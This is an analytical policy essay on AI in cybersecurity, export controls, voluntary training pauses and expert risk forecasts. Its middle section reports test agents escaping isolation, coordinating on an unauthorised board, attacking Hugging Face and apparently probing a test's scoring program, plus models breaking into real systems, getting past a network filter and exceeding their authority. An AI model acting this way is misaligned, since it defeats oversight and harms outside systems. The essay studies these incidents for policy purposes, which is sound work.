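Owners can move faster than this. In December 2025, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, within hours of its disclosure. The number of vulnerable internet addresses fell by 63 per cent in two days, from 77,664 to 28,964, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). The two counts use different methods, but the owners of systems running React probably also had an easier job, since few of them were running software its makers had abandoned years before.

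AI could help with some of this work, such as searching a company's systems for hidden copies of PHP or testing whether a website still works on a newer version. But somebody still has to be responsible for the machine and willing to risk changing it.

### Would a delay have helped?

Tom's Hardware suggests that without AI, nobody might ever have exploited the PHP flaws, which would make them effectively harmless. On that view, limiting AI development would have protected PHP's users better than the search that uncovered the danger. Wiz's description of the exploit gives this some support. The exploit needed a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and frontier models made those steps much easier. But a government intelligence service can afford researchers that skilled, and they would have had no reason to disclose the flaws.

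The events of 2024 to 2026 also show the risk of relying on delay alone. PHP's developers knew of the underlying problem for two years while no attacker was known to have an exploit. Toner wants defenders to use this kind of adaptation buffer, but the developers did not settle on a fix during it. They made the flaw their top priority as soon as Calif showed that it was exploitable. More time might simply have prolonged the stalemate.

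A delay after the fix was available would have helped more. If attackers had needed another 30 days to build a working exploit, owners could have updated nearly 19 million services at the late-October pace before the attacks began. Most of the 24 million services on unsupported versions would still have been vulnerable unless their owners used the month to replace them. A rule that delays attackers' tools therefore protects owners who are already trying to keep their software updated, and does much less for the rest.

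### What the programmes found and repaired

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. About 50 partners had access at first, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Anthropic widened the programme in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), adding 150 organisations, according to later headlines.

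The partners mainly searched their own software. In the first month, they and Anthropic reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than it gets from human testers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reports its progress in a public ledger. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that, as of May, outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the 23,019 findings and confirmed 90.6 per cent of those.

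The share that gets repaired depends heavily on who owns the software:

| Who searched | Whose software | Flaws found or reported to maintainers | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, with Mythos Preview | its own browser, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Anthropic, by 30 November (self-reported) | its own internal systems | over 18,000 | over 18,000 |
| Anthropic, by May | open-source projects | 530 (serious flaws only) | 75 |
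| Anthropic, by 2 November | open-source projects | about 5,080 | 217 |
| Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | PHP | 2 | 2 |

Mozilla's engineers know their browser and can change it whenever they like. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program and receives a report from a stranger has to work out whether it is right, then write a fix that doesn't break other people's software. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

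By 2 November, Anthropic's total had reached 37,966 findings, with 217 fixes. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the number of fixes a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He noted that the ledger had gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes since 8 September. His earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), had found 202 fixes among 26,153 findings.

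The ledger almost certainly understates the repairs. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and Garrity had traced 442 publicly registered flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Mozilla alone had repaired more flaws than the ledger's total, so the ledger apparently leaves out what partners fix in their own products. But even if maintainers had made ten times as many open-source repairs as the ledger lists, they would have dealt with fewer than half of the flaws reported to them.

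The number of confirmed flaws is uncertain too. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It now offers maintainers a scanner and leaves them to judge the results. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

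Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real, but the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring files, found that 19 of the first 25 reports they judged described no vulnerability. The other six were of low severity. One program is not enough to judge Anthropic's claim, and curl's code may have fewer flaws left to find than most. But checking false alarms takes maintainers' time, so a scanner that works well on average can still make a particular project worse off.

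Garrity also noticed that duplicates, findings that somebody else had already reported, had risen from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months and made up over a fifth of the findings that Anthropic had made public. He reads this as evidence that others find flaws that are left waiting, and Calif and OpenAI's discovery of the same fault on the same day supports this. If attackers also find the same flaws, the overlap favours defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested, because each repair removes a flaw that attackers might well have found. It also makes the thousands of unrepaired flaws more dangerous, because attackers with a similar model are likely to find them too.

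The figure of 18,000 internal repairs comes from Amodei's post of 30 November 2026, which also announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thought the number typical of what AI was finding across the industry. The count is Anthropic's own, and a "security issue" can be anything from a serious hole to a careless setting. The number is still believable, because Anthropic can repair its own systems without anyone's permission. In another case, customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

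Comparable totals are harder to find for OpenAI's Daybreak. OpenAI said in September that it would use this programme to widen access to GPT-6 Astra and relax the model's restrictions on cyber work. @IT lists Daybreak Red and Claude Mythos among the tools that researchers used on PHP. Through a second programme, Patch the Planet, OpenAI gave Calif and the PHP Foundation access to its models. The PHP case is therefore the best field evidence about OpenAI's tools. The researchers confirmed both flaws with working exploits, and the developers repaired them, but two confirmed flaws don't show how often the tools raise false alarms.

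Google runs Big Sleep itself. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* dates Big Sleep's first discovery of an unknown flaw in real software to late 2024, well before the other programmes began. That discovery showed that the method works, but it is little evidence of how many flaws the method finds or how many of those get repaired.

### Attacks, and what part AI played in them

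In June 2026, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models were months away from being able to launch major cyberattacks and overwhelm government and business defences (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). That spring, Google had already confirmed the first case of criminals or spies using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

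The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, beginning in September. Attackers connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools so the models could plan an attack, check the results and try again. Some of these attacks interrupted services or gave the attackers a foothold. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the weaknesses were not new and the tools did nothing that ordinary attackers could not already do. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is confirmed use of AI, but it falls well short of what the agencies warned of in June.

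Defenders also have less time than they used to. A model can turn a flaw into a working exploit in hours, a job that once took an experienced professional weeks or months, according to The Indian Express's *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. In a post reprinted in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth puts the mean time from disclosure to exploitation at minus seven days, which means that on average attackers start exploiting a flaw a week before it is disclosed.

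That average can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after publication. Suppose they exploit nine flaws three days after publication, and a tenth, which they discovered themselves, 97 days before. The mean is (9 × 3 − 97) ÷ 10 = −7 days, although defenders had three days' notice of nine of the ten flaws. The average also covers only flaws that somebody exploits. Of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, VulnCheck knew of 1,363 that attackers had used, or 1.4 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026).

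The outages of mid-November were less directly connected with AI. Microsoft's services failed on 12 November, US aviation authorities grounded flights nationwide on the 13th, American banks had trouble on the 16th, and the National Security Agency's classified internal network went down on the 17th. Perlroth wrote that people were calling the surge of flaws behind such troubles "the vulnpocalypse". But the official explanation was that most of the failures came from bad updates, and she added that what she was hearing did not contradict it.

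The experts and officials who spoke to Reuters were also unsure of the causes, but thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. If he is right, AI contributed to the outages by helping defenders find more flaws than anyone could repair carefully. The NCSC's advice to fix serious flaws within hours carries the same risk, since a hospital that installs an untested patch may lose its records system for a day even without an attack.

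On 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion and took some services offline. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The department had no evidence that personal data had been lost, and payments continued as normal. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the tools or the attackers, and its investigation continues, so AI's role is still only a suspicion, though one held by people with access to the evidence.

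The PHP emergency has so far done less harm than people feared. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the first confirmed successful attack was on decoy servers that a security researcher had set up. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting the flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks had said that the flaws were used to breach a European government, but withdrew the claim. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose controls were open to the internet. Exploiting the flaws on a live system proved much harder than demonstrating them. Other break-ins may still come to light, since careful intruders try not to be noticed.

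### How to tell who is ahead

A count of repaired flaws does not show what share of the flaws was repaired. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs would have removed 90 per cent of the security issues in its systems if there were 20,000 in total, but only 9 per cent if there were 200,000. The count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as PHP2Shell, and it rises when programmers write worse software, because there is more to repair.

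Attack counts have different faults. They can include defensive checks. Of the roughly 250,000 requests Fastly stored from tools named after the PHP flaws, about a third carried labels describing them as such checks. A count can also include a million failed attempts by one attacker with an AI agent but miss another attacker's quiet break-in on the first try. Better detection also makes the number of attacks appear to rise.

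A more useful measure is the number of machines open to a flaw that attackers already know how to exploit, multiplied by how long they stay open. By a rough calculation from Censys's figures for PHP, 42.3 million vulnerable services would have added up to about 169 million service-days of exposure from 22 to 25 October if nobody had installed the fix. With the updates owners installed, the total was about 141 million, so the fix removed only about a sixth of the exposure in those four days. The true reduction was larger, because this calculation counts sites that were offline or behind a good firewall as open.

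On this measure, AI helps defenders when it finds a flaw well before attackers do or gets a fix onto machines sooner, and it helps attackers when it shortens the time they need to build an exploit. A programme that reports 10,000 flaws but gets few fixed barely changes the total, and might raise it if the reports leak.

The small number of PHP break-ins shows that exposure doesn't always lead to damage. To learn whether AI defence reduces damage, researchers would have to compare losses from successful attacks at organisations that use it with losses at similar organisations that don't. Glasswing's first partners include some of the richest and best-defended companies in the world, so comparing them with an ordinary hospital would prove little. It would be fairer to compare them with the organisations that joined a few months later, provided that both groups were alike in other ways and reported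 every break-in.

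## The field record of restrictions and pauses

Comparing a restriction with what would have happened without it is hard because a chip ban or a pause in training usually happens once and leaves no similar group of developers unaffected. The best alternative is to examine each case separately and ask what the restriction stopped, for how long, what continued in the meantime, and what would probably have happened anyway.

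### Advanced chips for China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, but Chinese developers have stayed close behind. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The AI Futures Project estimated a lead of four to eight months. Both figures are judgments, and neither shows how large the gap would be if Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted.

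Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, attributes the American lead mainly to better access to compute, which suggests that the controls work. He also thinks the lead may not last, because China is determined to close the compute gap. The best-known counterevidence is DeepSeek's reported $6 million training cost, which led many people to conclude that a shortage of chips hardly mattered.

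Amodei disputed that conclusion in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He said the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained six to twelve months earlier should cost a quarter to a half as much. He said DeepSeek had made real innovations but that its costs followed the existing trend. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei favours strict controls, but his fourfold figure is not far from the earlier estimates of 2.8 and 3.2.

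By the same arithmetic, a developer who trails by six to twelve months needs only a half to a quarter of the compute the leader used. The present gap is therefore about what one would expect if Chinese developers had that much compute and equally good methods. But the gap would also fit if they had much less compute and distilled American models, or if they had more compute and weaker methods, so its size alone cannot show how much the controls have achieved.

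Smuggling makes the effect harder to judge. Official sales figures leave out smuggled chips, so Chinese developers appear to have less compute, and to use it more efficiently, than they really do. A company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would let the US Commerce Department regulate such remote access.

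Controls can also disappear when the government changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports country by country and covered models' parameters. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

If the controls do widen the gap, they give American companies more time to slow down without falling behind. They do nothing to stop an American company from losing control of its own AI.

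### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was switching both models off for all customers. Its older models remained available.

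The order gave no details of the danger. According to press accounts that Mayer Brown summarises, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used the method could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review points out that the rule fits badly with a ban that covers every foreigner.

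Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the model's parameters or code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. It could argue that a rival can copy a model by distillation, using only the answers. But Harvard Law Review notes that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from them to the original code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

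On 26 June the department let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order completely. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. So the government used at least part of the time for a safety review, though this came after the public had started using the model.

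The order took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Anthropic had launched both models only days earlier and had restricted Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Trusted partners, including operators of critical infrastructure, lost access for two weeks, and the rest had to wait until at least 1 July. Glasswing had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month with an earlier model, or nearly 5,000 every two weeks, so a complete halt in searching might have delayed several thousand reports. But partners could go back to older models, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so the order probably delayed far fewer repairs than reports.

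Attackers also lost Fable 5, and with it any use of the bypass, but they could turn to other companies' models. The case shows that a government can remove a model that runs on a company's own servers from the market within hours. The same order would achieve little against an open-weight model, because people would already have copies.

At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month and began with a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he did not mind the safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A staged launch keeps a new model from defenders outside the group, but it is less disruptive than suddenly removing one they have begun to depend on. Both restrictions applied only to use, so Anthropic and OpenAI remained free to train more capable successors.

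### An attack that began in a test

A month later, the swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei showed why rules about release are not enough. OpenAI had not released the agents; they broke out while it was testing their hacking skills. Their main target was Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

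The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company didn't discover until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, so for a week after the attack ended it didn't know it had a loss of control to deal with.

Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped from internal tests that summer, and some broke into real systems, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents happened while it was deliberately running models without their usual cyber safeguards, and that in one case an outside company's test environment had the wrong settings.

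Neither a licence required only for release nor an order like the one in June would have prevented the attack. A cap strict enough to stop OpenAI from training the agents would have prevented it, but better isolation of the test computers or a monitor that detected the first unauthorised message might also have done so without limiting development. The attack therefore supports controls that begin before release, but it does not show that they must limit training.

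### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. It once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. PC Gamer quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

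Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held something back anyway. Most of the details about Anthropic come from Axios and from *Same Song, New Ticker*, published by the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches. The details about OpenAI come from its own account, *Path to Astra*, and from September reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Company and period | What it held back | What prompted this | What continued |
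|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | General release of Mythos | The model's hacking skill | Use by selected defenders from April |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some training and new product features | Unauthorised actions by its models | Preparation of Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September |
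| OpenAI, September 2026 | Other training and tool use by its most capable models, then the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent that got past a network filter, then tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI had tested by 1 December |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pre-training of its next model | A wish for better security and alignment | Release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

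Removing the pledge thus did not reliably indicate what Anthropic would do. The pledge had also offered little protection, since the company could cancel it at any time. In most of these cases, the companies stopped something because of a specific problem that they would probably have had to spend time on anyway. OpenAI kept one faulty model from the public by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but within about two months it had a successor that completed AISI's hardest range in less than half the time GPT-6 Astra needed.

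The delay to Mythos came closest to combining restriction with defensive use. Glasswing's partners could search for flaws while the public waited, which gave them the kind of head start that helps in the model of software flaws. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

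During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved pre-training researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. These measures are better evidence that a company used a pause for safety than a promise would be, though Anthropic wrote the criteria. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. He thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

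### Anthropic's winter delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

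Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Mathur reports that the company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began to replace outside software with its own. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it would assess whether people could still monitor the resulting model. This work was in addition to the repairs to its internal systems described earlier.

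Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. According to Johnson, it also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. The second restriction is unusual and directly addresses the danger that Hugging Face exposed, because it limits what a powerful model can do inside the company before outsiders have access.

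During the delay, Anthropic could still make other kinds of progress, such as improving its existing models through post-training. METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused about 80 per cent of the increase. At twice the pace, a six-week delay postpones as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier, but safety researchers also have more to keep up with.

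In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two for alignment. Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that. He also insisted that companies must use the time wisely, and so far the evidence that Anthropic did so consists of staff transfers and engineering projects. Stronger evidence would be a much better result for its next model on AISI's test for unauthorised actions, where Mythos 5 committed most of the violations, though part of that improvement might have come without a delay.

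### Did rivals slow too?

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which responsible practices at one company attract staff and customers and push other companies to copy them. In his second essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

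Some practices spread. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. On 30 November it also published a statement, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, saying that people must remain in control of superintelligence. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

There is much less evidence that anyone else slowed down because Anthropic did. OpenAI's pauses came before Anthropic's winter delay and followed incidents at OpenAI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That post is weak evidence for the exact number because the site republishes news. Google had said in September that it was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, but it announced no comparable delay alongside Anthropic's.

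Six weeks uses up 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose first place among them in that time. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

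### Who checked?

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, as Tech Trenches points out, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, is a partial check because it already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the company's models from theft. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even the newsletter's sceptical author believes that the company postponed something.

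Embedded evaluators could provide a better check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He concedes that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has let in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But thezvi writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect technical secrets.

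METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it measured the company's pace before the winter delay. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. The same experiment can serve both purposes, so an evaluator would need to see which jobs used the model and why. Tech Trenches found no commitment in the essay to have anyone check this or to publish a record.

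### A speed limit in law

Amodei thinks voluntary restraint is not enough because one careless company could endanger everyone. He wants Congress to make his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days compulsory and let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Goldstein writes that new models appear about every four months. If work on each model couldn't begin until the previous one existed, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle from about 120 days to 134, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it to 180 to 210 days. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait. The wait would matter most if the new model were much better at research than the older one, which is also when recursive self-improvement is most dangerous.

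To slow progress more broadly, Amodei suggests either limiting the compute that companies use for AI research or blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards companies for building safer technology. Gan's results support part of this, since a limit on capability research did the most good when developers used the spare time and chips for safety. The second option depends on tests that can measure whether the safeguards are good enough.

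Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious. According to Tech Trenches, the company had promoted a draft bill in Congress that leaked in October. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only to prevent an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That rule might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack in time, because the attack did little damage and OpenAI did not recognise it as its own until it was over. Amodei's November proposals go much further, but the proposed speed limit has no bill text or sponsor yet, according to the newsletter.

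### From six weeks to several years

A company that pauses voluntarily can choose a convenient time, exempt whatever it likes and resume when it wants. It has no reason to cheat, because it can end the pause. Under a long binding pause, some companies and governments would want to continue in secret, so the 2026 cases cannot show how well inspectors would catch them.

The cases also show little about what builds up during a pause. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a developer has 17 per cent more after six weeks and 64 times as much after three years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, the requirement drops by about 11 per cent in six weeks and by more than 95 per cent in three years. A pause long enough to be useful for difficult alignment research would face problems of overhang and evasion that barely arise in a six-week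 delay.

The harm to companies would not grow in proportion to the length of a pause. In a six-week delay, engineers can work on security and then return to their old work, and customers can keep using existing models. Over several years, staff might leave and investors might stop paying for data centres. On the other hand, a binding rule could be easier on each company than pausing alone, because its rivals would have to stop too. The small response to Anthropic's delay is therefore weak evidence that companies would resist a rule that applied to all of them.

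According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic argued in June that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development if necessary. A report OpenAI had published the day before argued, in effect, that democratic governments should decide. Goldstein quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause would be meaningful only if several leading developers in several countries stopped on the same terms and each could verify that the others had stopped. None of the pauses in 2026 met either condition.

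## Expert forecasts and public opinion

Nobody has tried a verified international pause, so the decision to attempt one rests partly on judgment. Forecasts and surveys show what people believe, how much they disagree and what a politician could support without losing votes. They can't show that a policy works, because respondents haven't seen it tried either.

### A forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

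The closest thing to a direct comparison of restriction and defence is a 2025 study of biological risk, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent.

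The experts then imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median forecast rose to 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they added two measures. Under the first, frontier models had to be closed, not open-weight, and companies protected them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Under the second, major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

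On the experts' figures, AI therefore added 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the two safeguards together removed 0.85, or about nine tenths. A development limit that kept the capability from ever appearing would presumably have left the risk near 0.3 per cent, so the safeguards do almost as well as a perfect limit. The remaining 0.1 points amount to at least 100 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 100,000), but nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely enough to rely on the difference.

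This supports early barriers against misuse more than it supports defensive AI, because the rule on closed models restricts release and companies can screen DNA orders without AI. The 0.4 per cent figure doesn't show how much each measure contributes. The experts also assumed that both measures would be in place, but a rule on closed models would have to bind Chinese developers too, and the screening software described earlier missed many redesigned proteins until its makers fixed it.

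### How good were the forecasts?

The experts also said the risk would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at working out why experiments had failed. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it when the institute and SecureBio ran the test in April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5 per cent from then on. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters some months later (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), the median was again 0.3 per cent. The panels were different, and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the results are not directly comparable. They do suggest that a test result can seem more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has happened.

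The 77 also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. Quoting only the median hides that some see a remote danger and others an urgent one.

Before giving their views on epidemics, the forecasters predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. These are the shares of novices they expected to complete the main tasks:

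| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups are too small to prove that superforecasters are better at this kind of forecasting. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. Across the two studies, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help someone doing laboratory work.

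After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters said they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. Since a better experiment can reduce the disagreement, there is good reason to repeat the trial before deciding how strict a limit should be.

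### Slow progress and rapid progress

The institute also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, who make forecasts regularly (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, the panel compared two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

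According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent in the slow-progress scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid-progress one. For a catastrophe by 2050, the figures were 1 and 5 per cent. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the main reason for the difference was that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

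The eight-point difference is not necessarily the benefit of limiting AI development, since progress in the slow future might be slow simply because AI turned out to be hard to build. A government that forces progress to slow could also provoke a conflict or leave an overhang, and the question didn't cover either.

The same survey allows a rough check on the argument that giving up AI means giving up protection against other dangers. In the rapid future, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. In the slow future, experts attributed about 30 per cent of the total risk to AI. If that share is 2 points, the total is about 6.7, and other causes again account for about 5. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but the experts don't seem to expect rapid AI to make the world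 much safer from other dangers.

The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to grow from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, and to $70 billion with rapid progress. The higher forecast suggests that the median expert doubts defenders would keep up with rapid progress, even though they would have better AI too. About half of the increase forecast under rapid progress is expected even if progress is slow. Many forecasters expected deception such as deepfakes to drive the losses, and software repairs do little against a convincing fake phone call from a relative.

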